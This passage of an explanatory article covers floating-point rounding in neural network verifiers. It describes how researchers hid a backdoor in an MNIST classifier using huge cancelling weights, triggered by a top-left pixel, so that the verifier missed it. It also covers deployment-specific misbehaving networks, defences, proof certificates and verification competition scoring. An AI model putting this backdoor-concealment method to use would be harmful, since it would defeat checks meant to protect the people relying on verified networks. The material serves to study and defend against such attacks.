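where ω is a huge number and B is the output of an earlier neuron, which equals 1 for half of the inputs. For those inputs, the true result is 1. The deployed network adds the bias of 1 last, so it also gets 1. But if a 64-bit computer adds 1 to ω = 2⁵⁴ first, the 1 disappears in rounding, and subtracting ω leaves 0. The solvers that MIPVerify uses made this error, so MIPVerify never saw the neuron switch on.

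Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 combinations of ω and another weight with three solvers. MIPVerify wrongly reported every network robust. A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to notice, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers, where the average weight per layer is only about 6.5 or 2.1. MIPVerify still wrongly reported robustness with all three solvers in more than 92% of cases at ω = 2⁵⁴, and in every case when ω was larger.

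They then used the switch to add a backdoor to an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network changes its prediction to the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so with ε = 0.1 an attacker can always activate the backdoor. Every test image therefore has a counterexample or is already misclassified, but MIPVerify reported an error rate of 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

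As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. The two huge weights then no longer cancel exactly. About half the time, the mismatch keeps the neuron off permanently, which disables the backdoor. Otherwise, the neuron's output becomes too large for rounding to hide. In a test of the second case, MIPVerify detected the backdoor for 98.3% of the images. The change didn't affect the network's accuracy on unaltered images, but the researchers expect that other rounding attacks are possible.

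In that attack, the real-number network has counterexamples, but rounding in the verifier hides them. *No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász and colleagues (2025), describes networks that misbehave only in certain deployments. For example, a network may swap the two classes in one deployment but behave like the real-number network in others. Szász and colleagues say such networks mislead every sound verifier they know of.

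For example, the sum ω − ω + 1 is always 1 in real arithmetic, so a verifier can correctly prove that it is never 0. But a computer that adds 1 to ω first gets 0. An attacker could use this result to trigger the harmful behaviour, which the verifier would miss because it analyses the network in real arithmetic.

### Allowing for rounding errors

A verifier can allow for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose it adds 1 to ω = 2⁵⁴ and then subtracts ω. The next 64-bit floating-point number after ω is ω + 4, so the sum lies between ω and ω + 4, and the result lies between 0 and 4. This range includes both the true answer, 1, and the rounded answer, 0.

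But if the verifier subtracts ω from itself first, nothing needs rounding and its range contains only 1. This is correct for real numbers, but a network that adds in the other order outputs 0. The verifier's bounds must therefore cover the order and precision that the deployed network uses. Some verifiers do this for straightforward sums, and PyRAT's developers say in Kaulen and colleagues' report that their tool accounts for floating-point errors. Jia and Rinard note that switching to the Winograd algorithm or a lower-precision chip could invalidate such a guarantee. They recommend specifying which implementations a verifier's results cover.

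Some mixed-integer solvers avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions. Jia and Rinard doubt that these solvers would be fast enough for neural networks. The solvers' results would also apply only to a network that itself computes exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered this.

A simpler remedy is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example by verifying ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999. A verifier could also require the margin to stay above a small positive threshold. In the running example at 32 bits, rounding changes the margin near its minimum by less than 10⁻⁶, so a proof that the real-number margin stays above 10⁻⁶ also covers the rounded network. However, the verifier can then no longer prove robustness for networks whose margins are positive but below the threshold.

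An allowance for rounding error guarantees nothing unless someone has calculated how large the error can be. Multiplying all the scores by 10⁷ multiplies the error too, and in the backdoor attack a single rounding error changes the predicted digit.

Restricting the network's numbers can remove the problem. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every activation is a multiple of another, the exact result of each sum is a multiple of the two steps' product. Suppose this product is 0.001 and the rounding error is always below 0.0005. A computed value of 0.2998 must then come from an exact value of 0.300, and rounding to the nearest multiple gives the same answer on any hardware. Jia and Rinard note that there is much less research on training and verifying such networks than on training and verifying ordinary ones.

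### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate lets a reader check a robustness claim without trusting the verifier that made it. The certificate lists the cases into which the verifier split the problem and, for each case, the multipliers that combine the network's inequalities into a positive lower bound.

For the running example with c = 1.7, the certificate could record the split on h₂ from the branch-and-bound proof:

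- If h₂ is off, the margin is 1.7 + x + 6h₃. Since x ≥ −1 and h₃ ≥ 0, the margin is at least 0.7.
- If h₂ is on, the margin is 1.7 − 3x + 6h₃. Adding three times h₃ ≥ 0 to three times h₃ ≥ x − 0.5 gives 6h₃ ≥ 3x − 1.5, so the margin is at least 0.2.

A separate program checks that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. It can use exact fractions, because checking a bound takes much less work than finding it. Small errors in the multipliers weaken the bound only slightly. If rounding had changed the two multipliers of 3 to 3.0000001 and 2.9999999, the checker would still confirm a bound above 0.1999.

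In 2022, Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to produce certificates, and in 2025 NeuralSAT's developers published a method for generating and checking them. Kaulen and colleagues say that the verification competition has a long-term goal of requiring certificates from every tool. Certificates can be large because they must include an entry for every case the verifier closed, and hard problems can have many thousands of cases.

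An exact checker would reject any certificate for the backdoored MNIST network, because the property is false. It could also catch software bugs like those SoundnessBench exposed. But it would not detect the attack by Szász and colleagues, because the proof is correct for the network in real-number arithmetic. To protect the deployed network, a certificate must also cover its rounding.

### Borderline counterexamples in the competition

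In 2025, the competition's organisers found for the first time that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore calculated the results twice. The first calculation accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they ran it, and the second allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table shows the scores and the number of incorrect answers, including missing counterexamples.

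| Tool | Score, exact | Score, with tolerance | Errors, exact | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The tolerance added 433 errors. Each tool's number of "holds" answers fell by exactly as much as its errors rose, so all the extra errors were claims that a property holds. SobolBox made 382 of them. It bases such claims on sampling, and its developer describes them as unsound.

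The CIFAR-100 benchmark shows how much the rule can matter. NNV reported that 190 of the benchmark's 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so their results conflict on at least 19. Under the exact rule, NNV had no errors and won the benchmark. Rounding may not explain all the conflicts, because NNV's entry included a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

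A tolerance can also penalise a correct proof. If c = 1.5000005 in the running example, the minimum margin is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the network is robust. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, x = 0.5 would still count as a counterexample.

The 2026 rules, described by Ladner and colleagues, require the input to lie exactly within the perturbation set. The organisers then run the network on the processor of the team's chosen machine type, using fixed versions of Python and ONNX Runtime, a program that runs neural networks. A counterexample earns full points if the output violates the property exactly or comes within 10⁻⁴ of doing so, but only an exact violation overrules a rival's proof. With c = 1.50005, for example, one tool could earn 10 points for proving the network robust and another could earn 10 for submitting x = 0.5 as a counterexample.

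Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases remain unsolved, because ONNX Runtime also rounds its results. With c = 1.5 + 2⁻²⁴, the runtime could return a margin of 0 at x = 0.5, depending on the order in which it adds. A verifier that had correctly proved the real-number network robust would then lose 150 points. Using the same software for every check makes the competition's decision reproducible, but another implementation could give a different answer for the same input.
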